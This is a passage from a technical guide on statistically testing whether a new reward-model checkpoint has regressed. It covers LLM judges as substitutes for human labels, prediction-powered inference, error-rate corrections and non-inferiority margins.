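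The strongest LLM judges are now a reasonable substitute for human labels where correctness is objective but no program can check it. If 10% of pairs are disagreement pairs and a judge is 96% accurate on them, its errors can shift the result by at most 0.8 points, which is too little to reverse a 2-point change. The team should confirm the 96% on its own disagreement pairs, which are probably harder than the average JudgeBench question.

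Correctness labels don't measure tone, level of detail or format. A checkpoint could pass every test on maths and code while getting worse at predicting which explanation people prefer. The team would need human labels to detect that decline.

### Two tests for replacing annotators

Researchers have proposed statistical tests to decide when an LLM is good enough to take an annotator's place. In the alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The procedure is:

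1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compare how well the LLM and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the LLM.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is larger than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the LLM's lower cost. The null hypothesis is that it isn't.
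4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, if three people vote A, A and B and the LLM picks A, the LLM beats the third person on that item and ties with the other two. Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with at least one prompt style.

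The test needs the same people to label every item, which large preference datasets rarely offer. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one of them with the LLM's label. It then compares agreement within the mixed panels to that within the all-human panels, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The null hypothesis is that the LLM lowers agreement by more than a set margin, which by default allows disagreement (one minus alpha) to rise by a tenth.

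About 100 items often suffice. In simulations, an LLM that was more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. LLMs that were less accurate than the people passed less than 5% of the time. On real data, 18 LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset. On MultiPref, a preference dataset whose annotators often disagreed, the all-human panels had an alpha of 0.28. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

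Both tests help rule out poor judges, but passing doesn't show that a judge measures the difference between two checkpoints without bias. The tests average over all items, and if the checkpoints disagree on 10% of pairs, a sample of 100 contains only about ten such pairs. If the judge from the reversal example is 85% accurate on the pairs where the checkpoints agree, its overall accuracy is 83%. When a typical annotator is right 80% of the time, that judge should usually pass either test, given enough items. Yet the annotators' errors, if random, would only make the true loss look smaller, while the judge's errors make it look like a gain.

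Running the test on disagreement pairs alone wouldn't fix this, because neither test compares s_new with s_old. Omar and colleagues describe a related failure on a conversation-safety dataset, where four LLMs passed when all annotators counted as one group, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. They also note that their test can't detect errors the LLM shares with the annotators, and they advise against relying on it when human alpha is below 0.2, as it was in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

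### New versions of the judge

Even a judge that works well may change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight judges gave to the same machine learning research proposals.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | more lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
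| Gemma 3 to 4 | stricter by 0.11, within sampling error | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | more lenient by 0.45 | 59% |

The average is misleading for Mistral because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. It could distinguish good work from bad on a code review task, so a judge that fails on one kind of material may work on another.

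Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before switching to a new version of the LLM. They advise against using the new version if its scores have collapsed to one value. If the order of the items has changed by more than repeated runs of the same version would explain, they recommend scoring everything again. If only the average has moved, they recommend adjusting the scale.

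When a judge that compares two responses is upgraded, its labels change if the new version ranks some pairs differently, but not if it shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose a team labels its test set with one version of a judge, stores the old checkpoint's accuracy, and then relabels the set with a new version to test the new checkpoint. If the two versions disagree on 5% of the labels, that alone could move the accuracy by up to 5 points. Both checkpoints need to be tested on the same labels, so after an upgrade the team has to score the old checkpoint again. An open-weight judge is easier to keep fixed because the team can store the weights, whereas a provider may change or withdraw a model behind an API. The prompt and settings also need to stay fixed.

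### Adequate uses

LLM labels are safest when the change is large. The direction of the result is right if the judge favours one checkpoint by more than unequal accuracy could explain. If s_new and s_old could differ by as much as 20 points, the judge must favour one checkpoint on more than 60% of disagreement pairs, plus a margin for sampling error, so the 58% in the reversal example would not have been enough.

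To estimate the gap, the team can have people label a random sample of the disagreement pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then calculate s_new and s_old separately. The number of labels needed depends heavily on the judge. For a 2-point change at 10% disagreement, the table shows how large a gap would cancel the change and how many human labels it takes to rule out a gap of that size. These label counts are minimums because they apply only if the human labels are correct and the audit finds no gap.

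| Judge's accuracy on disagreement pairs | Share on which it favours the better checkpoint | Gap that would cancel the change | Human labels for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 8 points | 504 |
| 80% | 56% | 12 points | 171 |
| 90% | 58% | 16 points | 54 |
| 95% | 59% | 18 points | 23 |

A test with human labels alone needs 195. At 80% accuracy the audit saves almost nothing, and at 70% it costs more than the test it was meant to replace. The saving becomes worthwhile at around 90%, which the best judges reach on questions of correctness but not, on current evidence, on questions of taste. (Combining the two kinds of label makes better use of a small human sample, though Dorner and colleagues prove that it saves at most half the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.)

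The audit applies only to the two checkpoints it covers. The next checkpoint may share different errors with the judge, so the old values of s_new and s_old may no longer hold. An audit that finds no problem can also be wrong. On MMLU-Pro's maths questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the judges assessed the two models, which were almost equally accurate, yet both judges' labels showed a gap of about 4 points between them.

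Screening needs less certainty, because people make the final decision. A team with ten candidate checkpoints could use a judge from an unrelated model family to find the most promising two or three, or the domains where a checkpoint seems to have got worse, and then use its human labels there. But the team shouldn't treat "no change" as a pass. If a judge is 80% accurate on average but 12 points more accurate when the new checkpoint is right, a real loss of 2 points will show up as no change.

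## What is saved by combining a few human labels with many LLM labels?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to correct an LLM judge's result, whereas an audit uses them only to decide whether to trust the judge. The judge labels every pair, people label a random sample, and the average difference between the human and LLM labels on that sample is used to correct the judge's average on the rest. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced the method under this name in *Science* in 2023. Dorner and colleagues point out that an essentially equivalent method was used in 2018, but it improved the efficiency of human labels by only about 10% with the automatic text metrics of the time.

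### A worked example

Take 1,100 disagreement pairs, about as many as a pool of 11,000 pairs contains at 10% disagreement. The judge labels all of them and people label a random 100. On those 100, the judge behaves as in the reversal example: it favours the new checkpoint on 58 pairs, while the human labels favour it on 45. On the other 1,000 pairs, the judge favours the new checkpoint on 600. The calculation has three steps:

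1. Average the judge's verdicts on the pairs without human labels. The new checkpoint's share is 60%.
2. On the pairs with both kinds of label, subtract the judge's average from the human one. The correction is 45% − 58%, or −13 points.
3. Add the two. The corrected share is 47%.

Since δ = d(2q − 1), a share of 47% means the new checkpoint is 0.6 points less accurate than the old one. The judge's labels alone would have shown a 2-point gain.

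The correction works whichever checkpoint the judge favours. People labelled a random sample, so the judge's average error there is an unbiased estimate of its average error everywhere else. But the correction has sampling noise of its own. With N pairs that only the judge labels and n pairs that people label too, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

The first term is small because LLM labels are plentiful. The second depends on how often the human and LLM labels differ. In the example, they differ on 31 of 100 pairs, which gives a variance of 0.293 per pair, compared with 0.248 for the human labels. Plain PPI is therefore less precise here than using the human labels alone.

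### Weighting the judge's labels

The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other pairs − judge's average on the human-labelled pairs)

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human labels. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ( (1 + n/N) × Var(judge) )

which is 0.37 in the example.

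| Method | New checkpoint's share | Change in accuracy | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM labels only | 60.0% | +2.0 points | 1.5 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Human labels only | 45.0% | −1.0 point | 5.0 points |
| Plain PPI | 47.0% | −0.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Tuned PPI | 45.7% | −0.9 points | 4.6 points |

Tuned PPI makes the 100 human labels about as informative as 117. That is still far too few to detect a change of this size, and all three corrected or human-only estimates lie within about one standard error of no change.

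*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. A team can therefore reuse λ from an earlier comparison. A poor choice of λ makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it towards either checkpoint.

### The largest possible saving

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human-based and LLM-based scores of the same items. Even with unlimited free LLM labels, tuned PPI reduces the number of human labels by a factor of at most

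1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that for scores of 0 or 1, no other unbiased method does better with the same random samples. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², so a ρ² of 0.5 roughly halves it.

For disagreement pairs, ρ follows from the judge's accuracy. Score a pair 1 if the label favours the new checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Suppose each checkpoint is right on half of these pairs, and the judge has accuracy a whichever one is right. The human and LLM scores then both have a variance of 1/4. Both equal 1 on a share a/2 of the pairs, so their covariance is a/2 − 1/4. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

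ρ = 2a − 1

The table applies this to the running example, which needs 195 labels if people do all the work.

| Judge's accuracy on disagreement pairs | ρ | Largest saving | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 times | 164 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 times | 125 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 times | 99 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 times | 70 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 times | 37 |

These savings require many more disagreement pairs than the 195 in the original plan. If human labels alone would take n₀ pairs, and the judge labels M disagreement pairs in total, the formula that Chen, Guo and Li give for paired comparisons can be rearranged as

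(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M = 1/n₀

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) reduces human labelling but requires more computation. With an 85% accurate LLM judge and only 195 pairs on which the two checkpoints disagree, people still have to label all 195. With 500 such pairs they have to label 123, and with 1,000 they have to label 110. If the checkpoints disagree on 10% of pairs, finding 1,000 disagreements means running both on 10,000 pairs instead of 1,960.

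Errors in the human labels also reduce the saving. If people are wrong at random on a share η of the pairs, ρ shrinks to (2a − 1)(1 − 2η). With 20% human error, a 90% accurate judge saves at most a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.8, and a perfect judge saves only a factor of 1.6, because noisy labels make its verdicts hard to verify. The saving to plan for therefore depends on how often the judge matches the individual human labels that the team will buy. GPT-5.2 matched 68% of single votes on Chatbot Arena. If it did as well on the team's disagreement pairs, the largest saving would be a factor of 1.15, or about 25 of the 195 labels.

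### The factor-of-two theorem

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem states that the saving cannot exceed a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. It has four assumptions:

- People and the judge both give each item a score of 0 or 1.
- People label a uniform random sample.
- The method is unbiased.
- The judge's score matches the human one at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

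Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5. To see why such a judge helps so little, suppose a checkpoint and a judge are each right on 80% of preference pairs and make their mistakes independently. The judge marks the checkpoint wrong when they pick different responses, which happens on 32% of pairs, and the checkpoint is right on half of those. ρ² is then 0.26 and the largest saving is a factor of 1.36.

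If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit on savings rises in proportion. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could cut the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

Dorner and colleagues calculated ρ on two benchmarks to see how much judges could save in practice. On MMLU, they took language models' answers from a public leaderboard and used one model's answers to mark another's. The largest possible saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models marked the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 marked the weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and experts' preferences as the ground truth, the saving came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

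They also tried using a judge's probabilities instead of its firm verdicts. Llama-3.1-405B's probabilities always saved more human labels than its verdicts did. The savings factor slightly exceeded two when evaluating Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues prove that the correlation ρ can be zero at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. Xu and Sun's comparisons with one older model come close to this case, with a correlation of 0.18 that implies a saving of about 3%.

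#### Disagreement pairs

The limit does not necessarily apply to a comparison of two checkpoints, because its last assumption usually fails there. The theorem compares the judge's accuracy with the model's on the pairs that people sample. Over the whole test set, the team's checkpoints are about 80% accurate. On disagreement pairs, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies add up to 100% and each is close to 50%. A judge that is 70% accurate on these pairs is much more accurate than both checkpoints.

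The saving on disagreement pairs exceeds a factor of two once the judge is more than about 85% accurate. That accuracy is plausible for tasks with objectively correct answers but unlikely for those that depend on taste. If the judge is only 60% accurate on the close calls where the checkpoints disagree, it saves 4%, so it makes no practical difference that the theorem's limit doesn't apply.

Dorner and colleagues mention other ways around the limit, such as choosing tasks where judging is much easier than answering, or using specialised evaluators with plenty of training data. Their theorem also covers cheap human labels, so a team could use crowd workers in place of the LLM and specialists in place of the ordinary labellers, and calculate the saving with the same formulas.

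### The cheapest mix of labels

So far LLM labels have cost nothing. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out which share of items people should label when both kinds of label have a price. Let H be the human score and G the judge's, with prices c_H and c_G. The judge scores all T items, and people label each one with probability p. Dividing each human correction by p keeps the estimate unbiased. Its cost and variance are

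cost = T × (c_H p + c_G)

variance = ( Var(H) − E + E/p ) / T

where E is the average of (H − G)². For scores of 0 or 1, this is simply the judge's error rate. A small p saves money on each item but inflates the variance. The best compromise is

p = √( (c_G/c_H) × E / (Var(H) − E) )

If E is close to or above Var(H), the rule is to label everything by hand. Var(H) is 0.25 on evenly split disagreement pairs, so at a price ratio of 1% an untuned judge must be more than about 75% accurate to be worth using.

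Suppose the judge is 85% accurate and its labels cost 1% as much as human ones. Then E is 0.15 and

p = √( 0.01 × 0.15 / 0.10 ) = 12%

The cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to the cost per disagreement pair times the variance per pair. Under the mixed plan, each pair costs as much as 0.132 human labels and the variance is 1.325, so the product is 0.175. With human labels only, the cost is 1 and the variance is 0.25, so the product is 0.25. The mixed plan therefore costs 70% as much for the same precision.

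In the running example, people would label about 127 pairs instead of 195, and the judge would label about 1,030. At $2 per human label, the total cost falls from $390 to about $274. However, finding 1,030 pairs on which the checkpoints disagree requires a pool of about 10,300 pairs, and the $116 saving disappears if running both checkpoints on each extra pair costs more than about 1.4 cents. The cost might stay below that with logged responses and a small reward model, but probably not if the responses have to be newly generated.

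Choosing λ as well as p lowers the cost further, especially for weaker judges. The table shows how much labelling costs fall for the same precision when an LLM label costs 1% as much as a human label.

| Judge's accuracy on disagreement pairs | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 9% |
| 80% | 12% | 26% |
| 85% | 30% | 39% |
| 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 95% | 71% | 72% |

#### Sending the uncertain pairs to people

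If the judge is more reliable on some pairs than on others, people should label more of the pairs where it is likely to be wrong. The second rule from Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues makes a pair's chance of getting a human label proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that pair. Above an uncertainty threshold, people label every pair. The estimate weights each correction by the inverse of the pair's selection probability, as in active testing.

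Suppose the judge's 85% average accuracy comes from 98% on half of the disagreement pairs and 72% on the other half, and its stated confidence shows which half a pair belongs to. People would label about 4% of the first half and 17% of the second. This would cost 46% less than using human labels alone, compared with 30% less when people label pairs chosen at random.

In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the uncertainty-based rule needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive labels alone. On a subset with only the most and least certain comparisons, it needed about 50%.

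That experiment used no human labels, though. The "expensive" label was the majority of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on other comparisons to predict Gemini's verdicts. A small model trained to imitate a larger one should agree with it far more often than an LLM agrees with a person, so the 60% saving is a poor guide to how much would be saved with human labels.

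On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, both rules still beat human labels alone, but choosing uncertain items was little better than choosing at random. The judge's confidence predicted its errors poorly. When Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the uncertainty-based rule the judge's true errors instead, it often did much better.

Both rules also depend on quantities a team doesn't know in advance, such as the judge's error rate. The researchers either took these from comparisons of other models or estimated them from a first batch of 200 fully labelled examples. The second method gave smaller gains. In the running example, a first batch of 200 would already exceed the 195 human labels needed without a judge, so the team would do better to estimate the quantities from earlier checkpoints. If those estimates are out of date, the test loses efficiency but remains unbiased, because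 the formula uses the actual selection probabilities.

A team might also want to use early results to choose which comparisons people label next, but the ordinary PPI formulas don't allow for that. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the method to leaderboards that choose comparisons this way. Their version cut costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments. They also prove that with an imperfect judge, some random sampling must continue indefinitely for the ranking to remain reliable.

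### Measured savings

Experiments with real human preferences show modest gains. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) measure the gain by effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. They took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 language models, treated only a few as available, and used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on all of them. Tuned PPI raised the effective sample size by 20% to 25%, so 200 votes plus the judge's verdicts were as precise as 240 to 250 votes alone. Across several judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%.

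On evenly split pairs, the formula predicts a gain of 20% to 25% for a judge with about 70% to 72% accuracy. Current LLMs match single votes about that often, so a newer judge might not save much more.

Boyeau and colleagues found larger gains, of about 50%, in two tasks without human preferences: estimating the accuracy of image classifiers from their own confidence, and testing models that predict the effects of protein mutations. In the protein task, plain PPI did worse than using the measured data alone, but tuning fixed this. Boyeau and colleagues also warn that the method loses its guarantee if the labelled items are not a random sample of the pool. A team therefore can't combine old human labels on easy pairs with new LLM labels on hard ones.

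*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested a case closer to a regression test, with 20 comparisons between versions of a coding agent on 250 programming tasks. Unit tests determined whether each solution was correct. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the LLM judges' verdicts narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between versions by only 5%, about as much as 11% more labels would.

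Li derives a formula that helps explain why comparisons gain less than single scores. If the judge's errors don't depend on the version, and the two versions' results are equally variable, then

gain for the difference = gain for one version's score × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e)

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' true results, and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Successive versions mostly solve the same tasks, so r is high and the judge has little real difference to detect. Its errors on two separate pieces of code may still be largely unrelated, so r_e may be low. With an r of 0.7 and an r_e of 0.2, for example, a 40% gain for one version's score would shrink to 15% for the difference between the two versions' scores.

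Reward model tests on fixed pairs avoid part of this problem because the judge gives one verdict per pair and the team scores both checkpoints against it. When the checkpoints agree on a pair, a judge error affects both scores equally and cancels in the comparison. The formula ρ = 2a − 1 applies directly to the pairs on which they disagree.

### Corrections from the judge's error rates

An older way to remove a judge's bias is to measure its error rates and solve for the truth. Epidemiologists use this Rogan–Gladen correction (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For two checkpoints, it inverts the formula for q_LLM, the share of disagreement pairs on which the judge favours the new checkpoint:

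q = (q_LLM + s_old − 1) / (s_new + s_old − 1)

The denominator is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the worked example, s_new is 0.8 and s_old is 0.6, so J is 0.4. With a q_LLM of 60%, the corrected share is 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies every sampling error by 2.5. The standard error is 11.9 points, compared with 4.6 for tuned PPI and 5.0 for the human labels alone.

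Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that tuned PPI has the smallest possible variance for scores of 0 or 1. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other language models, treating a random 10% of the votes as known and using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96, too wide to be useful, with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

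Even the best of these results doesn't show a saving. The known 10% was 41 to 49 votes per comparison, and without a judge, the ordinary formula for that many votes gives an interval 24 to 26 points wide. The measured error rates imply that these judges could save at most 2% to 22% of the human labels, depending on the comparison, and estimating the correction from so few votes may have cancelled that saving.

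Other researchers accept a less efficient or slightly biased method in exchange for other benefits. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a pass-or-fail test for whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set, converts the limit into the corresponding failure rate in the judge's labels, and then makes that threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. The test has less power than PPI but shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes. It would have much more power if the error rates were known exactly, a difference that Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap".

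In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range based on the human labels. Their method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The restriction can bias the estimate. This matters more in a regression test than in most evaluations, because a small bias towards one checkpoint can look like a change.

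### Error rates from an earlier checkpoint

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a team could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every later checkpoint, whereas PPI needs new human labels each time. But reuse is only safe if the error rates stay the same.

In the reversal example, the judge favours the new checkpoint on 58% of disagreement pairs, so a true loss of 1 point looks like a gain of 1.6. Suppose the judge's accuracy was 80% on both sides in an earlier comparison, so J was 0.6. Correcting with those rates gives (0.58 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60, or 63%, which implies a gain of 2.7 points. The correction is designed for random errors that hide part of a real gain, so here it enlarges the bias.

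Fiedler shows that dividing by J always magnifies any mismatch in this way. In the MMLU-Pro biology comparison, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points ahead, but the judges' raw labels put it about 12 points behind. Correcting those labels with error rates shared between the models moved the two judges' estimates to 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Tuned PPI with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points. Borrowing another model's human labels doesn't let PPI avoid the problem, because Fiedler proves that the only weight that then removes the bias is λ = 1/J, which turns PPI into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

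Li found the same failure between successive versions of coding agents. The judges' comparisons were off by 3.8 points without correction and by 19.5 points when corrected with error rates from the older version.

An LLM judge's mistakes vary with the material it grades. In Li's study, LLM judges accepted faulty code more often when a more capable agent had written it, and the pattern held for eight configurations of a second coding agent. In a test of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between them because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

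The responses in fixed preference pairs don't change, but the set of disagreement pairs does, so s_new and s_old can shift even if the judge stays the same. Rerunning the judge on an old set of human-labelled pairs won't reveal this shift, because that check can only detect a change in the judge. The team needs human labels on a random sample of the current disagreement pairs.

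## When should a new checkpoint pass, fail or be tested further?

With enough labels, the team can measure a change in accuracy of 2 points, or even half a point. Whether a loss of that size should block a checkpoint depends on how it affects the language models trained with that checkpoint.

### From accuracy to training results

Frick and colleagues tested this link directly by training a language model with each of nine popular reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring response served as the chosen example, and a response at a randomly drawn rank served as the rejected one. A separate copy of Llama was then trained on each reward model's pairs, and Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models in 12,190 blind votes.

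Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted how the trained models fared, with a correlation of about 0.77. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because the study included only nine reward models and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weak domain during training.

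Two of the nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, differ by about as much as the team's target, with accuracies of 66.6% and 64.6%. The language models trained with them scored 1,216 and 1,209 on the Arena scale, each give or take 10. A 7-point lead means winning about 51% of votes, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 20,000 votes between the two models. But although InternLM2-20B-Reward beat the 7B version by 63% to 60% on PPE's correctness questions, the language model trained with it scored 31 Arena points lower.

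The link also depends on how the team uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven public tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They also used 17 reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In that training, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similarly good results. Training went much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model, even if its benchmark score was high.

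*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a case where the judge with the best test score trained the worst model. These judges check a response against a list of criteria and add up the results to get a reward. In the training method, GRPO, the language model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards.

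| Judge | Score on the fixed test (macro-F1) | Score of the trained model | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.643 | 12.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.864 | 0.506 | 100% |

The larger judge gave almost every response full marks, so GRPO had very little to learn from. Xie and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, based on eight groups of responses per judge. Pairwise accuracy can miss this problem because it ignores the size of the score gap.

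In other training experiments, accuracy predicted results inconsistently. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had comparable benchmark accuracy, but the language model trained with one kept improving while the language model trained with the other collapsed. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models and found that accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in training results, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%. The choice of test pairs may therefore matter more than a point or two of accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each ranking error by how much it would harm training. The weighted measure usually predicts training results better than plain accuracy, though sometimes still weakly.

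### Choosing a margin

None of these experiments establishes a fixed relationship between accuracy and training results, so a 2-point non-inferiority margin (ε, the largest acceptable loss) is a judgment. The Athene comparison suggests that a 2-point loss may be hard for users to notice. A team that uses its reward model to pick the best of several answers has more reason to set a tight margin than one that uses it for PPO, where results levelled off over a wide range.

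*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of picking a round number. To do this for a reward model, the team could occasionally train small language models with a few old checkpoints of known accuracy and see how large a drop in accuracy makes the language models visibly worse.

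The team has to set the margin before seeing the results, or it can choose one that the checkpoint passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, used a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, so it labels that analysis exploratory.

Some risks need separate checks, however small the margin. To look for saturated rewards, the team can have its current language model write several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then compare the spread of the two checkpoints' scores, each relative to its usual range. This check needs no labels. After a change of base model, a short training run is worth doing, because measuring accuracy doesn't detect the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found.

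### Why "no significant difference" isn't a pass

Suppose a team tests a new checkpoint on 1,000 pairs. The new checkpoint and the baseline disagree on 100 of them, and the new one is right on 45 and the baseline on 55. The measured loss is 1 percentage point, and the p-value is well above 0.05. But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1, so the checkpoint could easily have lost more accuracy than the team is willing to accept.

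If a checkpoint passes whenever the test finds no statistically significant loss, a smaller test makes a worse checkpoint more likely to pass. With 200 pairs, the test would miss a real 2-point loss about 85% of the time.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as its original and found that none stated a margin in advance. Singh also compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 maths problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but the two versions disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. By Singh's formula, it would take 2,730 problems to show that they were within 2 points of each other.

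### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new checkpoint has lost at least ε, and passes it only if the data contradict that. In practice, the team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the accuracy difference and compares it with −ε. (A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, which makes this a one-sided test at the 5% level.)

- Pass: the whole interval is above −ε.
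- Fail: the whole interval is below −ε.
- Undecided: the interval contains −ε.

The table shows five possible results on 1,550 pairs with 155 disagreements and a 2-point margin.

| Only new right | Only old right | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | +0.3 | −1.0 to +1.6 | Pass |
| 73 | 82 | −0.6 | −1.9 to +0.7 | Pass |
| 68 | 87 | −1.2 | −2.5 to +0.1 | Undecided |
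| 64 | 91 | −1.7 | −3.1 to −0.4 | Undecided |
| 50 | 105 | −3.5 | −4.9 to −2.2 | Fail |

In the fourth row, the checkpoint has almost certainly got worse, but the loss may be within the margin. On a larger test, a checkpoint can pass despite a statistically significant loss. Similarly, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models did significantly better in one language than the other on McNemar's test, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point margin.

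A checkpoint with an inconclusive test result shouldn't be deployed by default. The team can keep the old one or collect more labels under a plan that accounts for repeated testing.

#### The number of pairs

The sample-size formula resembles the one for detecting a change, with 1.645 in place of 1.96 because the test is one-sided:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / (ε + δ)²

Here δ is the true difference, which is negative for a loss. With equally accurate checkpoints, a d of 10% and an ε of 2 points, the team needs about 1,550 pairs and labels 155 of them. At the stricter one-sided 2.5% level, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses for its 2-point margin, the number of pairs rises to 1,960.

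| True change in accuracy | Pairs scored | Pairs labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 point | 690 | 69 |
| No change | 1,550 | 155 |
| Loss of 0.5 points | 2,750 | 275 |
| Loss of 1 point | 6,180 | 618 |

Compared with an unchanged checkpoint, an improved one needs fewer labels to pass, and one that has lost 1 point needs four times as many. Tightening the margin to 1 point also quadruples the number of labels an unchanged checkpoint needs. With the planned 155 labels, a checkpoint that has truly lost 1 point would pass about a third of the time.

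Singh applies the same formula to equivalence tests, which have to rule out a large gain as well as a large loss, but it underestimates how many pairs those tests need. Two equally good models tested on 1,550 pairs would pass both halves of the test only 60% of the time, and 80% power takes about 2,140 pairs. A regression test needs only the half that rules out a loss, because a checkpoint that is better than expected is acceptable.

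#### Wrong labels make it easier to pass

Random label errors make a loss look smaller, so they make false passes more likely in a non-inferiority test. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a checkpoint with a true loss of 2 points passes about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

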